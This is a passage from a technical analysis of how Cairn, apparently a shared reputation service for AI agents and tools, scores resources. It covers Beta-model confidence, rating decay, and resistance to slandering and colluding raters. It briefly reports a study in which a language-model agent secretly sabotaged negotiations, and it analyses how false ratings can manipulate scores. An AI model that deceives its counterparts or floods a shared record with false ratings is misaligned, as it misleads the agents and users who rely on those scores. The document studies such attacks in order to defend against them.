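A converter with 57 full-weight ratings that average 0.5 has the same composite as an unrated one, but its confidence is 0.95 instead of 0.

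An agent should treat these two differently. It can give the unrated converter a few conversions with known answers, and if the results are right, it has learned a lot with little effort. Testing the other is mostly a waste, because 57 ratings have already established that it is mediocre. If Cairn published only the composite, the agent couldn't tell which of the two it had.

When an agent asks Cairn for a recommendation, Cairn leaves out every resource with a confidence below 0.3. With k = 3, a resource needs an n of about 1.29 to pass this floor. One full-weight rating gives a confidence of only 0.25, but two are enough, and so are three inspections. The floor therefore removes resources that hardly anyone has tried, but it is far too low to serve as a quality check. The confidence from two ratings is also the same whether or not they came from different agents.

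The formula also ignores disagreement. Ten perfect ratings give a confidence of 0.77, and so do five perfect ratings and five zeros. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) uses a measure of certainty that rises with the amount of evidence and falls with conflict in it. The measure is the area between the Beta curve and the flat line where the Beta curve is higher, which shows how far the curve has moved from flat. The ten perfect ratings have a certainty of 0.72, and the evenly split ratings have 0.45.

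Ten good outcomes in a row give a more precise estimate of the success rate than five good and five bad, because a rate near 0.5 produces more varied records. Cairn's version is easier to explain and to invert, but the width of the curve reflects this difference, so it is more useful to an agent that needs to know how precise a score is.

### Other ways to handle thin evidence

Cairn pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5, which is neutral on the scale but not necessarily typical. In Chard and colleagues' study of agents on Moltbook, 73% had an average rating above 0.65, so a newcomer at 0.5 would look worse than most of them.

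The usual alternative is to shrink scores towards the population's average. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (2007), start every member at the community's average reputation. They shrink only once, by adding C imaginary ratings at that average, with C normally set to 2. A larger C makes new evidence count for less. The film site IMDb used to rank its top films similarly, but added 25,000 imaginary votes at the site's mean of 7 out of 10.

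*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a community average to score language-model agents that bid for work in a simulated labour market. One set of simulations added only one imaginary rating, equal to the community average, so an agent's first job counted as much as that average. If the average were 0.7, a newcomer that failed its first job completely would fall to 0.35. In Cairn, the same failure lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.458.

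The community average is the better guess for a resource that nobody has tried, if newcomers resemble existing members. But it gives every newcomer credit for other members' good work, and an operator with a bad record could get that credit by returning under a new name. Jøsang and Haller note that a system can raise or lower the starting score to make entry easier or harder.

Websites that rank products often need a more cautious score than a plain average. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) compares an item with two positive ratings out of two and an item with 100 out of 101. A plain average ranks the first item higher. Miller ranks items by the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true share of positive ratings. The range is wide when there are few ratings, so its lower end is low.

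Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, later called this method a "hack" and proposed another based on the Beta distribution. The designer chooses a number L, which is how many times worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. The method then ranks each item by the value below which 1/(1 + L) of the area under its Beta curve lies, or one sixth of the area when L = 5.

These methods can disagree about which tool an agent should try. The table shows their results for five records. The population method uses a community average of 0.7 and C = 2, and the Wilson method uses a 95% interval.

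| Ratings so far | Plain average | Cairn | Population average | Wilson lower bound | Beta, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 1 good of 1 | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.207 | 0.408 |
| 2 good of 2 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.342 | 0.550 |
| 40 good of 100 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.406 | 0.309 | 0.355 |
| 100 good of 101 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.946 | 0.969 |

All the methods except the plain average put the tool with 100 successes first. They differ over the tool that fails 60% of the time. Cairn ranks it last, below a tool that nobody has tried. The Wilson bound ranks it above both the tool with one success and the untried tool, since Miller's code gives unrated items a score of 0. With L = 5, the Beta method ranks it between the untried tool and the tool with one success, and a high enough L would put it above both.

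The right order depends on how much harm a failure could do. If a failed call wastes a second and the agent can spot the failure, it should prefer the untried tool to one with a known 60% failure rate. If a bad tool could corrupt a dataset or leak a password, a known failure rate may be safer than an unknown one. Cairn publishes the same composite for every caller, but an agent can build a more cautious ranking because it can calculate α and β from the composite and the confidence.

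### Is one number enough?

The composite score can be the same for a resource that is always mediocre and one that is excellent half the time and useless the other half. Jøsang and Haller give the example of one service with ten average ratings and another with five of the worst rating and five of the best, both of which score 0.5. They propose keeping a separate count for each rating level and publishing all the counts. In their model, the erratic service has an estimated 45% chance of receiving the worst rating next time, compared with 3% for the mediocre one.

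A ranking formula can also account for how much ratings vary. *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* gives a lower bound on the average rating, which falls as the ratings become more scattered. On a scale of one to five stars, ten ratings of three stars give a bound of 2.66, while five ones and five fives give 2.25. Both sets average three stars, but a cautious agent would choose the service with the consistent ratings.

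Cairn keeps a separate score for each of its seven dimensions, and an agent can rank all the tools of one kind by any of them. A higher score is always better, so 0.9 for latency means fast. An agent with a user waiting can rank converters by latency, and one about to run out of context can rank them by how little context they use. For the two dimensions that concern tokens and context, the rubric requires the rater to include a measurement in its explanation, such as 18,000 tokens used where 10,000 would be normal, so that others can check the score. The dimensions are optional, so a resource with 20 ratings may have only three for latency, and those three support only a weak claim.

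Separate dimensions don't help if a resource is good at one kind of work and bad at another. *AgentReputation* therefore keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task. Its main example is a security audit of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88%, and 30 security audits at 85%, confirmed by expert reviewers.

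If every task had equal weight, Cairn's formulas would give the debugger a pooled score of 0.916 and the auditor 0.847, so the debugger would get the job. *AgentReputation* uses only the security cards. Those cards list at most ten audits for the debugger, checked by automated scanners, and 30 for the auditor.

Separating the tasks isn't enough, though. If the debugger passed all ten of its scans and each scan had full weight, Cairn's formulas would give it 0.821 for security against the auditor's 0.798. The auditor scores higher only if a scan counts for less than an expert review. If each scan has half weight, the debugger's score falls to 0.723. *AgentReputation* records how rigorous each check was, so a client can insist on evidence from expert review, which no number of scans can replace. Cairn's additive weights don't guarantee this, as the converter with the attractive documentation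 shows. However, *AgentReputation* is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the rigour of a check.

Other work with language-model agents gives some support for separate records. Chiu and colleagues track each agent's reputation separately for each type of job. As they raised the number of job types from 1 to 64, jobs were shared much more equally among agents, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.70 to 0.24 (0 means equal shares). Agents could specialise and build a good reputation in a niche. The simulation changed the variety of work and the number of records together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the records.

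In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent's reliability depends heavily on the task, so its past record may not predict how well it will do on the next one. Their system combines the answers of agents that debate a question, weighting each agent by its record and the quality of its current answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the system reached 66.75% accuracy with no attackers present, 7.5 points above the best of seven alternatives, one of which used Beta scores. Results without attackers were mixed on the other tasks. The system also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model, so the gain on MATH may not come entirely from assessing the current answer.

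Separate records leave less evidence in each one, and Cairn's double shrinkage then lowers the scores sharply. Twenty perfect ratings in one record give a score of 0.895, but divided equally among five kinds of task they give 0.690 for each. One compromise is to start each specialised record from the resource's overall score instead of from 0.5. Jøsang and Haller's formula allows this, since its starting point can come from another reputation system. But the debugger in the example would then start with a score above 0.9 as a security auditor, which is the mistake that *AgentReputation* sets out to prevent. The compromise is sensible only where skill at one task predicts skill at the other, as it might for a converter that handles both temperatures and pressures.

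## How quickly should old ratings lose their weight?

The Beta model assumes that the converter's success rate never changes. If the converter works 200 times and then breaks permanently, the model's estimate of its success rate falls to 0.5 only after another 200 calls have failed. New evidence therefore has to count for more than old evidence. But if the converter hasn't changed, giving its old ratings less weight discards accurate information.

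Some memory systems for agents drop a fact only when a newer one replaces it. Chard and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit reputation, because a service that is getting worse produces weaker results without contradicting anything in the record. Cairn therefore continuously reduces the weight of every rating as it ages.

### Counting ratings or counting days

Each time a new rating arrives, Jøsang and Ismail's system multiplies the existing totals of good and bad evidence by a forgetting factor, λ, and then adds the new rating. With λ = 0.9, the newest rating has full weight, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Setting λ to 1 keeps every rating at full weight, and setting it to 0 keeps only the latest. *MiniRep*, the 2026 system for agents that debate a question, takes the same approach. Each update keeps 85% of an agent's old score, and an agent's score doesn't change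 if it gets no new feedback.

Cairn instead discounts ratings by elapsed time. A rating loses half its weight every three days (the half-life, h), whether or not new ratings arrive. After t days without new ratings, Cairn has multiplied α − 1 and β − 1 by 2^(−t/h), so α and β drift back toward 1, their value before anyone rated the resource.

Suppose the unit converter receives 100 full-weight ratings a day, and a specialised materials database receives one a month. After a long run of such ratings, the two schemes give these results:

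| | Factor of 0.9 per rating | Half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Converter: time for a rating to lose half its weight | 1.6 hours | 3 days |
| Converter: effective evidence | 10 | 433 |
| Database: time for a rating to lose half its weight | 6.6 months | 3 days |
| Database: effective evidence just after a rating | 10 | 1.001 |

The per-rating factor gives both resources the same amount of evidence, but the converter's comes from the past few hours and the database's from the past couple of years. A network fault that makes ten calls in a row fail would cut the converter's average from 1 to 0.35. The database's year-old ratings keep 28% of their weight, and its score stops changing if people stop rating it. Anyone can also reduce the weight of all earlier ratings to a tenth by submitting 22 new ones.

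Cairn's rule avoids these problems, but by the time the database gets its next rating, the previous one has about a thousandth of its original weight, so the database never has more than one rating's worth of evidence.

### How much evidence can a resource hold?

With a fixed half-life, a resource's evidence stops growing once it fades as fast as new ratings arrive. Evidence n fades at a rate of n × ln 2 / h per day. If r full-weight ratings arrive each day, the two rates are equal when

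n = r × h / ln 2,

which is about 4.3r when h is three days. The table shows where a resource with nothing but perfect ratings would settle.

| Ratings per day | Effective evidence n | Confidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.511 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 4.33 | 0.59 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 0.88 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 433 | 0.99 | 0.994 |

A tool that gets one perfect rating a day will never score much above 0.70. (If the ratings arrive exactly a day apart, the score varies between 0.685 and 0.719.) To hold a score of 0.9, it needs about five perfect ratings a day.

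Jøsang and Haller age ratings once per time period and found a similar ceiling. With λ = 0.9 and one top rating in every period, the estimated chance of another top rating levels off at 0.855. The ceiling disappears in their example when the starting score follows the community's average, and they expect the same in a community of any size. But their example community has only one member, and in a mixed community the average would still pull down the scores of the best members.

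A resource needs about 0.3 ratings a day, or one every 3.4 days, to keep its confidence above Cairn's floor of 0.3 on average. If the ratings are evenly spaced, confidence at this rate is still below the floor about half of the time, and staying above it throughout takes a rating every 2.5 days. A resource rated once every seven days never reaches the floor, so Cairn never recommends it.

### Rarely used scientific sources

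Many scientific databases are in this position. A database may collect only a few ratings a month because the dozen laboratories that depend on it query it only when they start a new project. Thin records are common in Cairn's live collection, where the average resource has 4.3 ratings. Even if all of those ratings had arrived today at full weight, confidence would fall below the floor in about five days.

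A short half-life suits ratings of a web service, because the service may go down at any time. It suits ratings of a database of measured critical temperatures much less, because last year's check of the values is probably still good. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that the rate of fading has to match the field, with a half-life of years for scientific literature. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes halving trust in an agent skill about every 69 days after its last update. Trust falls towards zero instead of neutral, on the grounds that unmaintained software accumulates unpatched vulnerabilities.

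Under the steady-state formula, a resource that gets one full-weight rating a month needs a half-life of about 27 days for its average evidence to reach the floor, and 90 days for perfect ratings to produce a composite of 0.70. Cairn's operator can change the half-life, but the paper describes a single setting for every resource.

*ReputationChain* (2026), a design for supply chains, makes old ratings lose weight more slowly for participants with many verified interactions. This helps a once-busy supplier that is now less active, but does little for a database that has always been rarely used, because such a database never accumulates enough interactions.

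Cairn keeps the original ratings in its log even as their weight fades. An agent can retrieve them with their explanations and decide for itself whether a six-month-old check of the database still matters. The operator can also replay the log with a different half-life to see how the scores would have differed.

### Twelve days of silence

The table shows how the composites of two resources change over 12 days without new ratings. One starts with 20 units of perfect ratings and the other with 20 units of ratings of zero.

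| Days without a rating | Effective evidence | Confidence | Composite, all perfect | Composite, all zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.821 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.723 | 0.277 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.626 | 0.374 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.557 | 0.443 |

Both fall below the confidence floor just before day 12, even though neither resource has changed. Cairn stops recommending the good one, and the bad one's score rises towards neutral. An agent that treats low confidence as "no signal" will handle the bad resource like one that nobody has tried.

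An agent that knows k can still recover the warning, because fading shrinks good and bad evidence in the same proportion and so leaves the weighted average of the ratings unchanged. On day 12, it can undo the shrinkage and find that every rating was zero, while an agent that looks only at the composite will see 0.443.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, fades all of α and β, including the starting values, so the mean stays the same and only the amount of evidence behind it falls. The good resource would keep a mean of 0.95 and the bad one 0.05. This preserves the warning about the bad resource, but a good resource that has not been rated for a long time would still look excellent to any agent that ignores the evidence count.

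### Should bad ratings last longer?

There is a good case for letting bad ratings fade more slowly than good ones. An agent that wrongly avoids a working converter can usually find another, while one that trusts a broken converter may corrupt a dataset. Most of the faults whose duration Iannillo and colleagues could measure were permanent. If the warning about such a fault fades after 12 days and nobody has repaired it, another agent has to rediscover the fault. Prost argues that reputation should be easier to lose than to gain, but warns that this works only if new identities cost something.

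But people do repair faults. *TIP* (2026), a protocol for connecting industrial devices, lets scores drift back to neutral so that devices can recover from temporary failures. Recovery matters even more when agents act on the scores. If a permanent warning makes every agent avoid a tool, none of them will discover that it works again.

A compromise is to fade bad evidence more slowly. If bad evidence had a half-life of 12 days and good evidence kept a half-life of three, the resource with 20 units of zero ratings would stay above the floor for about 48 days. But this distorts ordinary records. If a tool works 90% of the time and receives a steady stream of honest ratings, its bad ratings would last four times as long as its good ones, and its weighted average would settle at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. False bad ratings would also do damage for four times as long.

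*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives evidence of bad behavior more weight from the start. One version of its reputation score, which tracks whether agents' reports are true, counts a false report k times as heavily as a true one (this k is unrelated to Cairn's constant). With the paper's default starting values, an agent can keep its reputation above the threshold with up to a third of its reports false when k = 1, but with fewer than one in eleven false when k = 5.

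In Cairn, a fourfold penalty would distort the steady record as much as the longer half-life would, but it would preserve the warning for much less time. Quadrupling a rating's weight delays its fading by only two half-lives, so the resource with zero ratings would fall below the floor after 18 days instead of 12.

The right rate probably depends on the type of harm. An outage report is stale within days, but a server that tried to hijack an agent deserves suspicion for much longer. Cairn's ratings can already record what went wrong, so an operator could set a different half-life for each type of harm, though Chard and colleagues don't propose this.

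### What the mathematics says about the rate

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out how much error a given forgetting factor causes. Until then, system designers had mostly chosen these factors by intuition. The researchers assume that a resource has several states, such as working and broken, each with its own success rate, and that it moves between them with fixed probabilities from one call to the next. Callers see the outcomes but not the state, so this is a hidden Markov model. The researchers also assume that the resource can always get from any state to any other, which excludes a service that breaks permanently, and that it doesn't cycle through the states on a fixed schedule.

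ElSalamouny and colleagues define the error as the expected squared difference between the true chance that the next call succeeds and the Beta model's estimate of it. They derive an exact formula for this error after a long history and apply it to a resource with four states, in which calls succeed 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. They then vary the resource's stability, the probability that it stays in the same state from one call to the next.

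When stability is below 0.5, the error is smallest with almost no forgetting. Recent outcomes then reveal little about the next state, so the long-run average is the better guide. If the resource never changes, forgetting again only wastes evidence. Forgetting helps in between, when changes happen but are rare. For the four-state example, the formula gives these values:

| Average stay in one state | Best factor λ | Effective evidence | Error at the best factor | Error with almost no forgetting |
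|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 0.62 | 2.6 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| 100 calls | 0.87 | 7.7 | 0.021 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 calls | 0.95 | 21 | 0.007 | 0.145 |

The best amount of evidence to keep is much smaller than the number of calls between changes. When a resource stays in each state ten times as long, the system should keep only about three times as much evidence, because that evidence becomes misleading after the next change. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour is stable. For m = 100, the rule gives λ = 0.99, which in this example produces an error of 0.080, nearly four times the minimum.

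Because these factors apply per rating, the best half-life in days depends on how often a resource is rated. Suppose two resources behave like the example and each changes state every 100 days on average. The best half-life is about a day and a half if a resource receives ten ratings a day, and about two weeks if it receives one rating every ten days. Cairn's three-day half-life is too long for the busy resource and too short for the quiet one. The exact numbers depend on the example, and resources with milder changes would need longer half-lives.

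ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that the choice of forgetting factor is critical because it strongly affects the results. A recent test with language-model agents found much less sensitivity. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated with the same counterparts over a series of games, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Agents rated each other after every game, and a Beta model estimated trust from the ratings. The agents identified the saboteur in 86.5%, 89.8% and 91.0% of cases with forgetting factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and in 89.8% with no forgetting. But the saboteur had the same aim in every game, so forgetting had little to correct, and the test is better evidence of the harm of forgetting too fast than of the benefits of forgetting.

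### Stored scores and live scores

Chard and colleagues simulated an agent that was inactive for a while, and found that the fading of its score looked abrupt to some readers and smooth to others. Cairn calculates the fading whenever somebody requests a score, but saves the result only when a new rating arrives. Readers who request the score live therefore see it drift gradually towards neutral, while those with a cached (stored) copy see no change until the next rating, when all of the accumulated fading appears at once.

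A cached score can be misleading. Suppose the resource with 20 units of perfect evidence goes nine days without a rating and then receives another perfect one. A reader who sees the live score watches it fall gradually from 0.895 to 0.626 and then rise to 0.671. A reader with a cached copy sees it drop from 0.895 to 0.671 when the new rating arrives, and might conclude the rating was bad.

Chard and colleagues advise agents to treat each score as an observation made at a particular time and to request a new score before acting. An agent that can't reach Cairn can still calculate how much weight the evidence has lost if it saved the confidence and the time along with the score, but it will miss any new ratings.

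### Why looking up a score doesn't renew it

Agents' private memories often follow the opposite rule. MemoryBank, a long-term memory system for language models that Chard and colleagues cite, weakens memories over time, following a model of human forgetting, and strengthens them each time the agent recalls them. Strengthening recalled memories makes sense for an assistant because a fact it keeps needing is probably worth keeping.

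In Cairn, only a new rating strengthens the record, because looking up the converter's score adds no evidence about whether the converter works. If lookups counted, popular resources would keep good scores based on old ratings, and an operator could keep its own score fresh by requesting it repeatedly, since lookups need no key.

Chard and colleagues compare this to "soft state" in computer networks, where information expires unless somebody refreshes it, except that in Cairn a resource can't refresh its own record. The rule weakens warnings more than praise. Agents that look up a bad score and stay away submit no ratings, so the warning fades even while agents are heeding it.

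## How many lying raters can a shared score withstand?

Cairn's formulas add up true and false ratings in the same way, so a score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its ratings. Chard and colleagues simulated a community of agents to test how much dishonesty the scores can withstand.

### The simulated community

The agents in the simulation rate each other instead of outside tools. At each step an agent chooses a peer, calls it, learns whether the call succeeded and submits a rating, which may or may not match the outcome. An honest rater gives 1.0 for a success and 0.0 for a failure. There are six kinds of agent:

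| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0.0 for every peer |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1.0 inside the group, 0.0 outside |
| Camouflage | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

These results come from the same simulation that compared scores with true accuracy, again with k = 5 and averaged over 100 random seeds. Because k is larger here than in the live system, the simulated scores stay slightly closer to neutral than live ones would.

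Only slanderers and colluders submit false ratings. The "persistent liar" gives false answers but rates its peers honestly, so it tests whether raters can expose a bad agent, not whether a score can withstand false ratings.

In the slander experiment, Chard and colleagues increased the number of slanderers and counted false positives, meaning honest agents that the system flagged as bad. The system produced almost no false positives while slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, it came to flag nearly every honest agent.

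### Why the failure comes at one half

Suppose every honest rating of a good converter is 1, and a share q of the evidence consists of false zeros. The weighted average is then 1 − q, and the earlier formula for the composite gives

composite − 0.5 = n²(0.5 − q)/((n + 2)(n + k)).

n and k affect how far the composite is from 0.5, but only q determines whether it is above or below. The composite therefore crosses 0.5 when false ratings reach half of the evidence, however much evidence there is and however strongly Cairn shrinks the score (the threshold is the same for k = 3 and k = 5).

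The score falls steadily as q rises, and a heavily rated converter still scores about 0.6 when 40% of its ratings are false. The collapse comes from using a fixed cutoff to decide which agents to flag. Chard and colleagues don't state the cutoff for this experiment, but they used 0.5 in a related one, which would explain the result.

Chance makes the threshold slightly less sharp. In the table, each rating of a perfect agent has probability q of coming from a slanderer, and an agent fails if its composite is below 0.5.

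| Share of slanderers (q) | Typical composite, 100 ratings, k = 5 | Chance of failing, 20 ratings | Chance of failing, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.687 | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.593 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 41% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.407 | 76% | 97% |

More evidence makes the change more abrupt because it reduces the effect of chance. In an evenly split group, slanderers also outnumber an honest agent's honest raters by one, because agents can't rate themselves. In a group of 20, for example, each honest agent has ten slanderers and nine honest peers to rate it.

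One half is also the best case, because the simulation's honest agents never make a mistake. If honest raters would give a resource an average of a, and the pass mark is p, a heavily rated resource fails once q, the share of its ratings that are false zeros, exceeds 1 − p/a. With a pass mark of 0.5, a tool that honest raters would give 0.7 fails when 29% of its ratings are false zeros. With a pass mark of 0.65, a perfect tool fails at 35% and the 0.7 tool at 7%. Raising the pass mark gives users better protection from bad tools, but makes it much easier for false ratings to make decent ones fail.

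### A majority of ratings, not of raters

Suppose three agents call the converter and each gives it 1.0. A slanderer then submits four ratings of 0.0. The weighted average is 3/7 and the composite, with k = 3, is 0.461, so the converter fails even though three of its four raters were honest and satisfied. Chard and colleagues describe no limit on how many times one rater may rate a resource. Raters also choose the weight of their own ratings, and a slanderer has no reason to claim less than 1.0.

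At the live collection's average of 4.3 ratings per resource, five false zeros are enough to outweigh the existing ratings. Even a long record is vulnerable, because ratings lose weight as they age. Twenty perfect ratings that are six days old have a combined weight of five, so six new zeros outweigh them. If a database gets one honest rating a month, two false zeros are enough at any time.

A score's reliability therefore depends on the share of false ratings each resource receives, not the share of liars in the community. Ten slanderers among a thousand raters are 1% of the community, but if all ten target a database that six laboratories use, they outnumber its honest raters. The simulation doesn't test this, because its slanderers give a zero to every peer they call instead of concentrating on a chosen target.

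An operator could cap the total weight of each rater's ratings of a resource. If the slanderer's four zeros counted as one, the converter would score 0.595 and pass. But an agent that had called the resource 500 times would have no more influence than an agent that had called it once. A cap also gives a slanderer a reason to open more accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how well the operator checks who can open them.

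### Would a median be safer?

If 40% of a perfect converter's ratings are false zeros, the mean rating is 0.6 but the median is still 1. The median stays accurate until false ratings become the majority, then drops straight to 0. The mean falls below 0.5 at the same point, but its gradual decline gives some warning.

The median also hides real faults. If a converter fails on 30% of calls, 30% of its ratings are honest zeros, but its median is still 1, the same as that of a tool that never fails.

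A better version averages each rater's own ratings first and then takes the median across raters. Suppose six honest agents have called the converter ten times each, and their averages are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Four slanderers give it only zeros. The honest raters' mean is 0.7, but across all ten raters the mean is 0.42 and the median is 0.55. The slanderers still lower the median, but as long as they are a minority they can't pull it below the lowest honest average. This version also limits each rater to one vote, however many ratings it submits. But it needs several ratings from each rater of each resource, and few resources in Cairn's live collection can have that many.

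### Dropping the raters who disagree

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter for the Beta system that removes outlying raters. It draws a Beta curve from each rater's ratings of the resource. If the overall score falls in the extreme tail of a rater's curve, the filter drops that rater, recalculates the score and checks the remaining raters again.

The table shows the filter, with a 1% tail at each end, applied to ten raters who have each rated a perfect converter five times. The scores are plain Beta means, without Cairn's second shrinkage.

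| Honest raters | Slanderers | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.692 | 0.973 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.596 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.404 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.308 | 0.027 |

The filter removes almost all the damage from slander while honest raters are a majority. Once they are a minority, it discards their ratings instead of the liars', and the slander does more damage than it would with no filter.

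The filter also needs more than one rating from each rater. A curve based on a single zero is so wide that the filter drops the rater who gave it only if the overall score is above 0.9. With seven honest raters and three slanderers who have each rated once, the score is 0.667 and the filter drops no one.

Even with an honest majority, the filter can suppress true warnings. Suppose 20 agents have each reported five successes, and then the converter breaks. The next three agents each report five failures. The overall score is 0.863, so the filter classifies their reports as false and removes them. An agent that then checks the broken converter sees a score of 0.990.

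### Checking raters against experience

A rater in the minority can still be right, so it makes more sense to judge raters by how accurate their earlier reports were. Teacy (2005), in *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, describes TRAVOS, a system that does this. Each time an agent receives an opinion about a provider and then uses that provider, it records the opinion and the outcome together. When the same source offers a new opinion, the agent looks up the outcomes that followed similar opinions from that source and estimates the probability that such opinions are accurate. The lower the probability, the more it pulls the new opinion towards neutral.

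In Teacy's example, an agent needs a supplier of web content and asks three sources about one candidate. Two give favourable reports, but the third is secretly a competitor and reports far more failures than successes. If the agent simply pools the reports, the candidate's estimated success rate is 0.32. But on 15 earlier occasions this source gave a similarly poor opinion, and 11 of those interactions went well. TRAVOS therefore calculates only a 0.4% probability that the source's poor opinions are accurate, and gives its report almost no weight. The estimate rises to 0.62, and the agent picks the candidate.

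A source might try to recover its influence by claiming more experience than it has. TRAVOS makes this exaggeration less and less effective by adjusting the spread of the source's Beta curve. If the agent instead halved the number of interactions that a source reported, the source could cancel the reduction by doubling the number.

Teacy compared TRAVOS with the Beta system and its majority-based filter. An agent had to estimate the success rates of 101 providers, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, from the reports of 20 sources. It had no experience of the providers but had a record of how accurate the sources had been. Accurate sources reported what they had seen, while liars reversed it, so a success rate of 0.9 was reported as 0.1. As a baseline, Teacy also tested guessing 0.5 for every provider.

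With liars present, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the filter, and it improved as the agent learned more about its sources. The filter's error stayed the same because the filter doesn't learn from past reports. Both methods beat the constant guess when half of the sources lied, but both did worse than it when all of them lied, TRAVOS by less. When every source lies, an agent using TRAVOS can at best learn to ignore them all, which takes time.

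That learning period is the main obstacle to using TRAVOS in an open community. In another of Teacy's experiments, half of the agent's sources lied, but the agent also had some experience of its own with the providers. With ten past interactions per source, using the sources' reports temporarily made its estimates worse than relying on its own experience alone. With 20, this no longer happened. An agent that reads ratings from hundreds of strangers may never get to check 20 reports from any one of them. To check a report, it also has to know whether a call really succeeded, and agents often miss silent errors.

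### Comparing reports with what an agent already believes

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, wanted a check that works before the outcome is known. They studied networks where wireless devices pass on each other's messages and some devices drop messages they should forward. Each device keeps two scores for every other device it deals with, one for how well it forwards messages and one for how honestly it reports on others. The scores are separate because a device can forward messages well and still lie about its neighbours. Cairn's simulation doesn't include this case. Its slanderers always give wrong answers, so ignoring ratings from low-scoring agents would work better there than against a slanderer that ran an excellent tool.

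When a device receives a report, it compares the report with its own current estimate. If the two differ by less than a fixed threshold, the device accepts the report and gives it a small weight, for example 0.1. If they differ by more, it rejects the report unless it already trusts the reporter. Either way, it adjusts the reporter's honesty score.

Because each device starts from its own observations, this defence doesn't depend on an honest majority. Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated networks in which 10%, 50% and 90% of devices were untrustworthy, and concluded that false accusations remained low. Devices that used reports also detected misbehaviour much faster than those that relied only on their own observations.

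A liar can pass the test by exaggerating only slightly. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that such lies do little harm, because a report that passes is already close to the device's own estimate. But that estimate includes the reports the device has accepted, so each small lie could shift it and allow a larger lie to pass. If the device has few new observations of its own, its estimate could drift far from the truth. Liars can also build trust by telling the truth for a while, or by repeating other devices' reports as if they were their own.

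Honest reporters can also fail the test. When a good device turns bad, the first witness's report contradicts everyone's existing record. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore chose to give less influence to reports from devices with poor honesty scores rather than punish those devices, but the first warning may still be ignored.

The test is least useful when an agent knows nothing about a tool, which is when a community record should help most. Such an agent starts with an estimate of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, it would accept strangers' reports between 0.25 and 0.75 and reject reports that the tool is excellent or useless.

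Credence, a system for rating files on the Gnutella network, compared raters across many files instead of one and gave more weight to users whose past votes correlated with one's own. Someone new to a file could then rely on people they had agreed with about other files. This also works without an honest majority, but two users need enough votes in common, and Cairn's live ratings are too sparse for that. A liar can also exploit it by rating 49 tools honestly and lying about the fiftieth, because the liar's votes still correlate almost perfectly with those of honest users. Any score based on a writer's general record has this weakness, including the trust scores that SuperLocalMemory, a memory system for AI agents, keeps for the agents that write to it.

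### What a few trusted ratings can do

Without some outside check, no method of combining ratings can identify the honest raters once they are a minority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. Suppose one rater in five is honest. The rest can split into four groups that each match the honest group's level of agreement and kinds of error, but with the names of the tools shuffled. The result is five equally consistent groups with different lists of the best tools, and nothing in the ratings shows which list is real.

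A few ratings from somebody the user trusts can show which group is honest. Suppose half of the tools are good, the honest group is always right, and the verdicts of the four false groups are unrelated to the truth. Each false group then has a 50% chance of matching the result of one trusted test. After ten tests on different tools, the chance that any false group has matched every result is about 0.4%. The number of tests needed is the same for fifty raters as for fifty thousand.

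Steinhardt and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Finding the groups is hard because each rater has seen only a few items, and two raters usually have none in common. The algorithm therefore works on the whole table of raters and items at once. It gives each rater a list of favourite items that fits that rater's own ratings, while keeping the lists to a small number of distinct patterns. Every list has the same total length, so raters can't gain influence by praising half the items. It then scores each list against the trusted ratings and combines the lists that do best.

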